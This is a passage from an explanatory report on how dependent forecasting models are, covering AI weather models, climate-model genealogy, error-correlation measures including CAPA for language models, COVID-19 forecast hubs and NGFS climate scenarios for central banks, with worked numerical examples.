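How the models compare on extremes also depends on the test. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that ECMWF's single physics-based forecast predicts records much more often than learned models do. It therefore looks better in tests that include only days when an extreme occurred, while learned models usually look better when false alarms count heavily. After allowing for such differences, the paper finds that all the models contain similar information about extremes.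 *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), which recalibrates each model's forecasts before comparing them, rates the learned models GraphCast and FuXi as the most informative in most settings.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general weakness in learned models. It found that learned models that give probabilities beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record-breaking heat over land, in every region and at every forecast range examined. The learned models missed fewer records, and observations from weather stations confirmed the result. They could still underestimate the worst records, as Garg and colleagues predict, while doing better than the physics-based ensemble.

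The study covers only heat. Large, relatively predictable weather patterns often cause heatwaves, so success in forecasting heatwaves is little evidence of whether learned models would have predicted Otis, a small hurricane that strengthened in less than a day. A service that issues a single learned forecast also gets none of the benefit that Wessel and colleagues found in probabilistic forecasts. If many services did this, they would tend to underpredict the same record.

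No one has yet broadly measured how closely the errors of learned models match those of physics-based ones. *WP-MIP* (2026), a project supported by the World Meteorological Organization, is collecting forecasts from physics-based, learned and hybrid models in one database. Researchers could use it to calculate error correlations separately for ordinary and extreme weather, which would show whether a learned model still adds independent information during extremes.

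## Measuring how dependent models are, 1995 to 2026

With a database of past forecasts, researchers can measure how dependent models are by comparing the models' forecasts, errors or code. The results can differ a lot, because each method misses some kind of dependence.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Averaging several forecasts is useful only if the forecasts differ. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, made this idea exact. Their paper, printed in 1995, concerns neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, but the result holds for forecasts from any source:

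squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − disagreement

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between each forecast and the average forecast. Suppose three forecasters put the probability of an event at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the event happens. Their errors are −0.4, −0.3 and −0.2, so their average squared error is 0.0967. The average forecast is 0.7, and the disagreement is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3, or 0.0067. The squared error of the average forecast is therefore 0.0967 − 0.0067 = 0.09.

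If the event doesn't happen, the members' average squared error is 0.4967 and the average forecast's squared error is 0.49, but the disagreement is still 0.0067. Changing the outcome shifts every error by the same amount, so the errors stay equally far apart. A bank can therefore measure today how much its models disagree about a loss that may occur next year.

A squared error can't be negative, so the members' average squared error must be at least as large as their disagreement. Large disagreement therefore always means that the average error is large. Krogh and Vedelsby used this fact to train five networks to reproduce a simple function. The networks learned the function better when each new example was the one they disagreed about most than when the examples were chosen at random.

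Small disagreement is harder to interpret, because the members may be accurate or may share the same large error. In a large ensemble whose errors average zero, the disagreement is about σ²(1 − ρ), where σ² is each member's mean squared error and ρ is the error correlation. The disagreement is 0.01 when σ² is 0.0125 and ρ is 0.2, and also when σ² is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9. But the average forecast has a mean squared error of 0.0025 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

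Squared distance suits the Brier score. Some forecasting contests use logarithmic scores instead, which punish confident mistakes more heavily. For these, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, measure disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two forecasts a and b with midpoint m, it is

½D(a, m) + ½D(b, m), where D(a, m) = a ln(a/m) + (1−a) ln((1−a)/(1−m))

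Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 have a divergence of 0.024, while forecasts of 0.79 and 0.99, which are also 20 percentage points apart, have a divergence of 0.062. The larger divergence makes sense because the difference between 79% and 99% matters a great deal to someone betting at long odds. But like squared disagreement, the divergence compares forecasts only with each other, so it can't detect an error they share.

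### Family trees of climate models

Climate scientists cannot yet check projections for 2100 against what happens, so they have looked for dependence in how the models behave today and where they came from. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) applied hierarchical clustering to the models' simulated temperature and rainfall. This method joins the two most similar models, treats them as one, and repeats until all the models form a single tree. If models A and B are 1 unit apart, and C is 4 units from A and 6 from B, then A and B join first, and C joins them at an average distance of 5.

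Masson and Knutti built their tree from the models' output alone, but it recovered many known relationships. Models were very similar when they came from the same institution, were successive versions of one model, or shared a version of the same atmospheric component. A follow-up on the next generation, also titled *Climate model genealogy*, found that the newer models matched observations better. Most still had strong ties to their predecessors, and some exchanged code with other models.

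Kuma and colleagues (2023) used model code to trace the ancestry of 167 models, according to the science magazine Eos, and identified 12 main families. They propose weighting families as well as individual models. If nine models belong to families of five, three and one, a simple average gives the largest family 56% of the weight, while equal family weights give it 33%. Weighting by family removed part of the difference between the last two generations of models in their predicted response to carbon dioxide.

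A family tree can miss dependence between models that share no code. Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, note that teams who rewrite a model from scratch often keep the same algorithms, and that all the models share many basic theories. Trees based on output can also overstate dependence. Two excellent models will produce similar climates because both resemble the real one, so a scientist who gives similar models less weight will penalise these two for their accuracy.

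### Two formulas for the effective number

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared errors instead. For 24 models and 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloud cover and wind, they subtracted the observed averages for 1979–1999 from the simulated ones to get a map of errors for each model and quantity. They then correlated every pair of models' maps and put the results in a 24-by-24 matrix.

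The eigenvalues of such a matrix, written λ, measure how much of the variation in the models' errors lies along each of 24 unrelated patterns. From these, Pennell and Reichler calculated

effective number of models = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If all the models have the same error map, one eigenvalue is 24 and the rest are zero, so the effective number is 1. If the maps are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the effective number is 24.

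The eigenvalue formula generally gives a different result from the averaging formula, n/(1 + (n−1)ρ). For three models with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair, the eigenvalues are 2.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the effective number is 3²/(2.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 1.32, compared with 1.15 by the averaging formula. When all pairs have the same correlation, the eigenvalue formula simplifies to n/(1 + (n−1)ρ²), which differs from the averaging formula only in that ρ is squared. This difference matters a lot when correlations are low.

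| Models | Correlation between each pair | Averaging formula | Eigenvalue formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.32 |
| 24 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 24 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 12.5 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 10 | 1.2 |

The last row shows the eigenvalue formula's main weakness. Two models with opposite errors are very useful together because their errors cancel, but the formula squares the correlation, so it gives them the same score as two models with matching errors. The eigenvalue formula counts distinct patterns of error, while the averaging formula measures how much an average improves on its members. The averaging formula is therefore the better choice for an institution deciding whether to buy a tenth model.

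The 24 climate models had an effective number between three and four by the eigenvalue formula, which would be about two by the averaging formula if every pair had the same correlation. Pennell and Reichler also removed from each map the part that followed the average error of all 24 models, which raised the effective number to 7.5, or to 9 by another method. These higher figures are useful for finding relationships beyond the errors common to all models, but they overstate the value of averaging because they leave out the errors that averaging can't reduce.

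Even after this adjustment, shared ancestry explained little of the dependence. Removing six models with close relatives in the set raised the effective number by less than 10%. So picking one model from each institution avoids near copies but still provides much less information than the same number of independent models would.

Annan and Hargreaves object that the effective number of independent models has no clear theoretical basis. They take the number to be eight and consider what this would imply about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles. The models' estimates ranged from 2.1°C to 4.4°C. If eight independent estimates were each equally likely to be too high or too low, all eight would miss on the same side only once in 128 cases, so scientists could be 99% confident that the true value lay within the range. Annan and Hargreaves find this implausible,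 given the limitations common to all climate models.

They are right that the figure can't support such confidence, but the main problem is which effective number they chose. Eight is calculated after removing the average error, which is the error most likely to make every model miss in the same direction. Three or four independent models would all miss in the same direction between an eighth and a quarter of the time, which is much easier to believe.

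### The shared-outcome trap

Identical forecasts of fair coin tosses have perfectly correlated errors, but unrelated forecasts can have errors that are almost as correlated. Suppose two people forecast each toss by starting from 50% and adding independent random noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Their forecasts have a correlation of zero, but their errors have a correlation of 0.96.

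The outcome, which both errors contain, is 0 or 1 with equal probability and so has a variance of 0.25. The noise has a variance of only 0.1², or 0.01. The errors therefore have a covariance of 0.25 and a variance of 0.26 each, and

error correlation = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96

The two forecasters are equivalent to 1.02 independent ones under the averaging formula. This correctly measures how much averaging reduces their total error, since the mean squared error falls only from 0.26 to 0.255. But no forecaster can get below 0.25 on a fair coin. Averaging halves the avoidable error, from 0.01 to 0.005, as it should for two independent forecasters.

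One remedy is to measure the error correlation of human forecasters on the same questions. On the coin tosses, people's errors would also have a correlation of around 0.96, so a similar figure for two models would be no cause for concern. The questions must be the same because the size of the effect depends on how predictable the events are. Spiro compares the correlation of 0.77 between language models with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but takes the human range from another study.

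As a rough check using Spiro's data, the combined human forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus had a mean squared error of 0.084 for the same 568 questions, while the variance of the language models' errors was about 0.16. If the models' errors had in common only the surprises that the human crowd also failed to foresee, their correlation would be around 0.5. The actual correlation was higher, which suggests that the models shared something more, though it may be missing information rather than faulty reasoning. The crowd could follow the news while a question was open, whereas the models received only the question and some background.

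Another remedy is to subtract a good reference forecast, such as a market price, instead of the outcome. For the coin tosses, subtracting 50% reduces the correlation to zero. But the reference must be much more accurate than the forecasts being tested. If it has noise of 10 percentage points, that noise enters both differences and produces a correlation of 0.5 between forecasters who have nothing in common.

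Researchers can also calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not. Within each group the outcome is constant, so it can't create a correlation. This fits the definition that Annan and Hargreaves recommend, conditional independence, which means that once you know the truth, learning one model's forecast should not help you predict another's. But some events are easier to foresee than others, and two well-informed forecasters will both give the easier ones higher probabilities. A positive correlation within the groups may therefore reflect shared knowledge as well as shared mistakes.

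### Measures for language models

Much of the work on dependence between language models uses multiple-choice tests, which have clear answers and thousands of questions. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) used patterns of wrong answers to build a taxonomy of language models, much like the family trees of climate models.

The simplest measure is how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions that both answered incorrectly, which Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. If a question has k options, two models that pick wrong answers at random will agree 1/(k−1) of the time, or a third of the time with four options. The measure leaves out questions that either model answered correctly, since two accurate models will agree on most of those. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law*, a 2026 test, reports 87%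 agreement among the models that failed a question.

Wrong options are rarely equally plausible, so agreement above 1/(k−1) doesn't by itself show that the models have a common origin. People might well choose the same wrong option too. A mistake in the answer key would also make two good models appear to share an error. The measure is useless for yes/no questions, because there is only one wrong answer and two models that are both wrong always agree.

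Kim and colleagues also asked models to rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and correlated the models' errors, measured as differences from a human's rating. The shared-outcome trap applies here too, because any quirk in the human's rating enters every model's error.

Another approach measures how much more often two models agree than their accuracy would predict. An older measure, error consistency, counts two models as agreeing on a question when both get it right or both get it wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate will agree on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 94%, their error consistency is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67. The measure ignores which wrong answer each model gives, so two models that err on the same questions score a perfect 1 even if their wrong answers always differ.

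Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, to fix this problem. It has the same form:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For observed agreement, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add the products, and average the result over all questions. If one model gives two options 70% and 30%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, their agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Using probabilities avoids treating 49% and 51% as opposite answers. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to correct answers, then

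chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂)/(k−1)

A CAPA of zero means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum.

The example below compares the three measures for two models that each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. For simplicity, each model assigns 100% probability to its chosen answer.

| Questions both get wrong | Same wrong answer | Agreement when both are wrong | Error consistency | CAPA |
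|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 4 | 33% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 0 | 0.05 |

Error consistency can't distinguish the first two rows, although the models choose the same wrong answer much more often in the first. Agreement when both models are wrong can't distinguish the first row from the last, although the models fail together three times as often in the first. CAPA distinguishes all three rows, so it is the best of the three measures to use alone for a multiple-choice test.

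CAPA is less suitable for forecasts. It is correctly zero for the coin-toss forecasters, but its chance agreement is calculated as if independent models made their errors on random questions, when some outcomes surprise everyone. Suppose two perfect forecasters correctly give one outcome a 90% chance in each of a series of events. Their CAPA is 0.39, although neither has made a mistake. If they must name the likelier outcome instead, they will be wrong on the same 10% of events, and their CAPA will be 1. CAPA therefore has to be compared with that of human forecasters on the same questions, just as ordinary error correlation does.

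### Why a calm period can mislead

All these measures are averages over mostly ordinary questions or dates, so they can miss tail dependence.

Suppose each model's error has a common component with a variance of 1 and a private component with a variance of 4. The error correlation is then 1/5, or 0.2, and ten models are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones. If the common component triples in a crisis, its variance becomes 9 while the private variance stays at 4. The correlation rises to 9/13, or 0.69, and the ten models are equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. This happens because the shared error has grown, even though nobody has changed a model or copied a competitor.

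A longer record may not reveal the danger. If ten of the year's 250 trading days fall in the crisis, the correlation for the whole year is only 0.25, and a rise from 0.20 to 0.25 would probably not alarm a risk manager.

Correlations don't always rise in a crisis, as the daily trading results of six large US banks showed in 1998. But a low correlation in a calm period is weak evidence that it will stay low. Pennell and Reichler give a similar warning about climate models. They measured similarity only in the present-day climate, and how well a model simulates today's averages may be a poor guide to how well it simulates trends.

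A more direct test is to count how often two models make their worst errors on the same forecasts. Out of 1,000 forecasts, each model has 50 errors in its worst 5%, and two independent models would share only about two or three of them. If they share 20, their worst errors coincide far more often than chance would explain. The test needs a lot of data, because with 100 forecasts each model has only five such errors, and a single shared one could easily be luck. Several of the worst errors may also come from one event, which makes them closer to one observation than to several.

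Where real crises are too rare to show whether models fail together, an institution can give all its models the same hypothetical crisis, such as a collapse in house prices or a sudden rise in energy costs, and compare their forecasts. Measuring disagreement doesn't require an actual outcome. If the forecasts differ widely, at least some of them must be wrong, and the institution can investigate where they differ. If the models agree, they may still all be wrong, so someone should check which assumptions they share.

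## Epidemic models and forecast hubs, 2020 to 2026

In March 2020, governments had to respond to COVID-19 with little data and few models to compare. A year later, teams in the United States and Europe were sending their predictions to public forecast hubs, which collected them in one format, scored them and combined them. The hubs' records show how useful a large group of epidemic models is, and when the whole group tends to be wrong.

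### Report 9

On 16 March 2020, the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team (2020) published Report 9, a set of simulations of the epidemic in Great Britain and the United States. The team projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to slow the virus.

CEBM's *Impact assessment of non pharmaceutical interventions NPIs to reduce COVID 19 mortality* (2020), an appraisal from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, gives the central assumption, a basic reproduction number (R₀) of 2.4. This is the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune. In the simplest epidemic model, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, R₀ determines the share of the population, z, that eventually catches the disease:

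z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

For R₀ = 2.4, the final-size equation predicts that 88% of the population would eventually be infected. Report 9's figure was 81%, probably because its simulation used more realistic contact patterns. Its projection of 510,000 deaths in a population of about 65 million therefore implies that roughly 1% of infected people would die. Another team that took the same R₀ and death rate from the same early data would have reached a similar total, even with very different code.

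Imperial College London's Report 9, *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, was mostly about what governments could do. Imperial projected that isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing people over 70 would cut peak demand for beds by two-thirds and deaths by half. Closing schools as well would cut the peak further but prevent only about 30% of deaths, presumably because fewer people would be immune when the measures ended. For stricter measures, with R₀ at 2.6, Imperial projected between 12,000 and 120,000 deaths, depending on the measures and on how many intensive-care cases triggered them, compared with 550,000 if nobody acted.

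Britain sharply tightened its restrictions on the day the report *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* was published. The modelling team estimated that the government's earlier plan could have led to 250,000 deaths, according to BusinessLIVE's *Sobering study on Covid-19 has UK ramping up controls* (2020). Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's coronavirus task force, cited the analysis the same day, according to The Independent's *Coronavirus*. According to the British government's web page for the report, the modelling had informed policy in the UK and other countries "in recent weeks", so ministers probably knew the main results before the public did. A serious mistake in the simulations could therefore have misled several governments at once.

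### Scenarios and forecasts

Ten days later, a widely shared article claimed that Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, had drastically revised his model. Truth or Fiction (2020) called this false and quoted his reply that deaths could still reach about 500,000 without the interventions. The lower numbers circulating at the time assumed that the interventions would continue.

The figure of 510,000 deaths was a conditional scenario, which projected what would happen in Britain if nobody acted. A forecast would also have had to predict how people would respond. Britain did act, so comparing the figure with the actual number of deaths does not show how accurate the scenario was.

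Critics can still test a scenario's assumptions, such as R₀ and the death rate, look for a scenario close to the policy that a government adopted, or check the code. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides files for reproducing the report's tables. The files received a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which someone else runs the code. This is good evidence that the program produces the published numbers, but it doesn't test the program's assumptions.

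Imperial researchers later estimated that lockdown had saved 470,000 lives in the UK by 4 May 2020, according to NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020). The estimate is weak as independent evidence for Report 9 because it also depends on a model of what would have happened without lockdown and comes from the same university.

### How the US hub worked

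The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. By May 2022, it had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

Each week, teams forecast the number of COVID-19 deaths in each state, usually one to four weeks ahead, and submitted 23 quantiles for each forecast (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*). A 97.5% quantile of 200, for example, means the team sees a 97.5% chance of 200 deaths or fewer. Pairs of quantiles form intervals, so the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles enclose a 95% interval.

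The hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour. Suppose a state has a 60% chance of closing its restaurants, with 100 deaths expected next month if it does and 300 if it doesn't. The expected number of deaths overall is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 300, or 180. But most teams made assumptions about policy and behaviour instead of averaging over the possibilities.

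The main measure of accuracy was the weighted interval score, which rewards narrow intervals but penalises those that miss the actual number. Lower scores are better. For a 50% interval of 40 to 60 deaths, the score starts at the width, 20. If 30 people die, the interval misses by 10, and the penalty is four times that distance, so the score is 60. The full score combines the results for all the intervals with the error of the median forecast. Cramer and colleagues compared each model's score with that of a baseline forecast that deaths would stay at last week's number.

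The hub's own forecast combined the teams' forecasts one quantile at a time. At first it used the mean, but in July 2020 it switched to the median, which a single extreme forecast can't distort. If five teams predict 100, 110, 120, 130 and 2,000 deaths, the mean is 492 and the median is 120. The CDC used this combined forecast in its official communications.

### What the ensemble gained

Cramer and colleagues evaluated 28 models, including the hub's own ensemble and baseline, from late April 2020 to October 2021. The table shows six of them. A score below 1 means the model outperformed the baseline, and a well-calibrated 95% interval contains the outcome 95% of the time.

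| Model | Weighted interval score | Absolute error | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 0.66 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 0.67 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 0.70 | 86% |
| IHME-SEIR | 0.79 | 0.82 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 1.21 | 31% |

IHME-SEIR came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. A SEIR model divides the population into susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered people and calculates how many move from one group to the next each day. IHME's central forecasts were clearly better than the baseline, but its intervals were far too narrow. A hospital that prepared for the top of the range would have been underprepared much more often than it expected. These scores don't cover IHME's first forecasts, which came before the evaluation began.

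The ensemble was only slightly more accurate than the best single model, UMass-MechBayes, but it was more reliable. It ranked in the top half for more than three-quarters of its forecasts, although it made the single best forecast less often than any other model. It was also the only model to beat the baseline in every location. Nobody could have known in April 2020 that UMass-MechBayes would do so well, and a health department that picked one model could easily have chosen one of the ten that did no better than the baseline.

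The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which covered 32 countries from March 2021, had similar results. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, found that its ensemble beat 91% of the individual models' scores for deaths and 83% for cases. For deaths one week ahead, an unweighted mean ensemble scored 81% worse than the baseline, while the median scored 39% better. Weighting models by their past accuracy barely changed the median's results.

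### Turning points

The US models tended to predict too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when deaths were falling. The ensemble did the same. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained the actual number of deaths less than 80% of the time.

Case forecasts failed more badly. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examines 9.7 million forecasts and finds that only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states and territories. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals for the following week contained the outcome less than half the time. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread. In the last set, the outcomes fell outside the 95% intervals in most places at every forecast horizon.

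Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because a rise in cases gives several weeks' warning of a rise in deaths. Cases have no equally clear early signal. But 24 of the 28 models of deaths used reported case numbers, so if a state ran short of tests, all 24 would have received the same misleading data. Only seven of the 28 explicitly assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period, so most had no direct way to anticipate a wave that ended because people became more careful.

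Other countries and diseases show much the same pattern. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that Australia's combined forecasts were too low at the start of waves and too high at their peaks. In FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting project, nearly all models were overconfident. From October 2022 to January 2023, as flu hospitalisations rose quickly and peaked, only one entry's 95% intervals contained the outcome more than 80% of the time, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. Its name, LUCompUncertLab-humanjudgment, suggests that it relied on people's opinions. This could mean that a different method helps when the usual ones fail together, but one entry in part of one season could also have been lucky.

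Scoring models only at turning points would favour any model that predicts a surge every week, because its false alarms at other times would not count. Cramer and colleagues therefore recommend judging models on both their overall record and their performance at important moments.

### Would 28 independent models have done better?

In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) argue that the hub's ensemble gained so little because its members made similar errors. The ensemble's absolute error was 34% below the baseline's, compared with 33% for the best single model and 13% for the median one. They calculate that 28 unbiased models with independent errors, each 5% better than the baseline, would together have been 97% better.

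That ideal figure is wrong because Dudley and Eisenberg divide the absolute error by 28. Averaging 28 independent forecasts divides the error variance by 28, so the typical error falls only by a factor of the square root of 28, about 5.3. Averaging would therefore cut the error by 81%, from 95% of the baseline's error to 18%, which is an 82% improvement on the baseline.

Their main point still holds after the correction, because 82% is still far above 34%. The formula for the variance of an average shows how much correlation would explain the gap. The expected results for 28 unbiased models, each with 87% of the baseline's error like the hub's median model, are as follows.

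| Error correlation ρ | Improvement of the average over the baseline |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 58% |
| 0.6 | 32% |
| 0.8 | 22% |
| 1 | 13% |

Dudley and Eisenberg measured an average correlation of about 0.60. At that level, 28 models are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, which gives almost exactly the improvement that the hub achieved. Some of this agreement must be luck, because they measured the correlation on forecasts of cases rather than deaths, and the real models differed in accuracy and had biases. But the agreement suggests that correlated errors alone could account for the ensemble's modest gain.

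When Dudley and Eisenberg sorted the models into three groups, the average correlation within a group rose to 0.82. They attribute the similarity to shared data and a narrow set of methods. Part of it must also come from surprises that no team could have foreseen, such as new variants. The correlations for individual pairs are less reliable, because different pairs of models overlapped in different periods. IHME's errors, for example, correlated positively with one model's errors and negatively with another's, although those two models' errors were strongly correlated with each other.

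### Scoring a model by its contribution

If errors are this similar, a hub needs to know what each model adds to the others as well as how accurate it is alone. Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, propose two ways to measure this. The simpler one removes a model, recalculates the ensemble, and sees how much worse the ensemble becomes. For single-number forecasts,

contribution = squared error without the model − squared error with it

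The other method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players. It repeats the test with every possible group of the other models and averages the results, giving each group size equal weight.

Suppose three models forecast 80, 90 and 130 deaths, and 100 people die. The mean forecast is exactly right. Without the third model, the mean would be 85 and the squared error 225, so the third model's contribution is 225.

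| Forecast | Squared error alone | Contribution, one model removed | Contribution, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 100 | 238 |
| 90 | 100 | 25 | 256 |
| 130 | 900 | 225 | 206 |

When models are removed from the full ensemble one at a time, the least accurate model contributes most because it is the only one whose forecast is too high. Including smaller groups in the calculation reverses the order, since an accurate model is more useful when few others are present. The first method is the right test for a hub that can count on all its teams. If teams often miss a week, the second is more informative, but the number of groups doubles with each extra model.

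In forecasts for Massachusetts in the week ending 25 December 2021, eight of the nine models that Kim and colleagues examined predicted too few deaths four weeks ahead. The ninth, CovidAnalytics-DELPHI, predicted far too many and had the worst score. It still contributed most to the ensemble because it pulled the mean towards the right answer, which is consistent with the disagreement identity.

Across ten models, 50 states and 109 weeks, the more accurate models generally contributed more to the ensemble's accuracy. But USC-SI_kJalpha improved the ensemble even though it was less accurate than MOBS-GLEAM_COVID, which made the ensemble slightly worse. When Kim and colleagues removed one model at a time, the mean forecast improved in five of the ten cases.

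Rewarding teams for their contribution could also encourage them to misreport. In the example above, if the third team expects 100 deaths but knows that the others will submit 80 and 90, it gains the highest contribution by submitting 130. This helps the ensemble but misleads anyone who reads that team's forecast on its own. Hubs can avoid this by publishing each team's contribution while still ranking teams on their own accuracy.

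### Hub practice in 2026

The CDC has coordinated combined forecasts for COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), and a hub for individual metropolitan areas is under development. England also moved away from single models, and *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* describes how government and academic teams there merged several into one projection. But Dudley and Eisenberg note that the hubs still mainly reward how accurate each model is on its own. They want hubs to publish each model's contribution and the correlations between models' errors, and to give more weight to models that differ from the rest.

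The newest evidence only partly supports this advice. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) built ensembles of every possible size from the European hub's models for five countries. Larger ensembles performed better and more consistently, but most of the gain came from the first three or four models. Correlated errors would produce this pattern. If the errors of equally good models have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging four models cuts the typical error by 16%, and adding more can never bring the reduction above 23%.

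However, Becker and colleagues found no clear benefit from model diversity. Ensembles that mixed mechanistic models, which simulate how infection spreads, with statistical ones did no better than ensembles of a single type. Ensembles also weren't more accurate when their models' forecasts differed more. Choosing the models with the best recent scores didn't reliably help either. Becker and colleagues advise hubs to collect about four to six models and take their unweighted median.

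This doesn't refute the case for independence, because a mechanistic model and a statistical one that learn from the same case reports may make the same errors, much as ECMWF's two weather ensembles seemed to. Becker and colleagues did not group models by their data or past errors, and few of their ensembles contained only one type of model. Their sample also had no near-identical models, so it provides no evidence about hubs with many near-copies. For now, combining four to six models is sensible advice for a hub whose members resemble the European ones.

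The median also limits what an independent model can add. In the example of three forecasts, the mean is exactly right at 100 but the median is 90, and the median would still be 90 if the third model had predicted 1,300. Using the median protects a hub from one absurd forecast, but it also gives little weight to a lone model that correctly predicts a surge.

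## Climate scenarios shared by central banks, 2017 to 2026

Central banks that study climate change need estimates for 2050 or 2100, so they can't learn from their errors as an epidemic hub can, by scoring its models within weeks. Many of these banks use the same set of scenarios.

The scenarios come from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a voluntary group of central banks and agencies that supervise banks and insurers. Eight institutions, including the Bank of England, founded it in December 2017, according to *Measure, Model, Tackle, Tailor* (2026), a speech by the Bank's James Talbot. By December 2025 the network had 147 members and 23 observers (NGFS, 2025).

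The scenarios cover two kinds of risk. Physical risk is the damage from warming itself. Transition risk is the loss from efforts to stop warming, such as a carbon tax that makes a coal plant worthless.

### From emissions to loan losses

To build the scenarios, research institutes start with a few integrated assessment models, which simulate energy use, farming, the economy and emissions together. Given a policy, such as net-zero emissions by 2050, these models calculate a path for carbon prices and emissions, and the emissions imply a path for temperature.

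Next, a damage function estimates how much output would be lost to the warming. A macroeconomic model called NiGEM estimates how that loss would affect variables such as inflation and interest rates. Banks feed these results into their own models to estimate how many borrowers would default. When a supervisor runs this exercise to see whether banks could survive, it is called a stress test.

The damage function is the hardest step, because a small effect on growth can add up to a large loss if it persists. Suppose 1°C of warming lowers growth by one percentage point in the first year.

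| How long growth stays one point lower | Output lost after 25 years |
|---|---|
| One year | about 1% |
| Eight years | about 8% |
| Permanently | about 22% |

All three rows match for the first year, which is the easiest to measure, and differ only for later years, when many other things also affect growth.

Until 2024, the NGFS used a damage function by Kalkuhl and Wenz based only on average temperature. In November 2024, it published its fifth set of scenarios, Phase V, with a new function from *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024). The new function also included temperature swings, total rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rain (NGFS, 2024). In this function, damage to growth lasts for some years but not forever, as in the middle row of the table.

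Phase V put the loss at 15% of world output by 2050, with 2°C of warming, and 30% by 2100, with 3°C. These were about three times the network's earlier estimates, according to *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions*, an analysis by the climate think tank Carbon Tracker.

Suppose a bank has $10 billion in loans and recovers half of what defaulting borrowers owe. If each 1% of lost output adds 0.2 percentage points to its default rate, a 5% loss of output costs it $50 million and a 15% loss costs it $150 million. Every bank with such a model would triple its estimate at the same time, however carefully it had studied its own borrowers.

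### Who uses the scenarios

NGFS membership doesn't show how many institutions use its scenarios. *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, lists six authorities that had used them in stress tests. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada used the second set, Singapore's regulator used the third, and Hong Kong's regulator and the Bank of Japan used the fourth. Private firms also use the scenarios for risk management, as PIK's *NGFS VI* notes, but there seems to be no public count of these firms.

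None of those six tests used Phase V, so the new damage function did not affect them. Later tests may have used it. The US Congressional Budget Office also relied directly on Kotz and colleagues' study in December 2024, according to Straight Arrow News' *Retracted climate study sparks calls for policy rollbacks and skeptical journalism*. The Times of Central Asia reports that the World Bank used the study's projections.

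### A mistake in Uzbekistan's data

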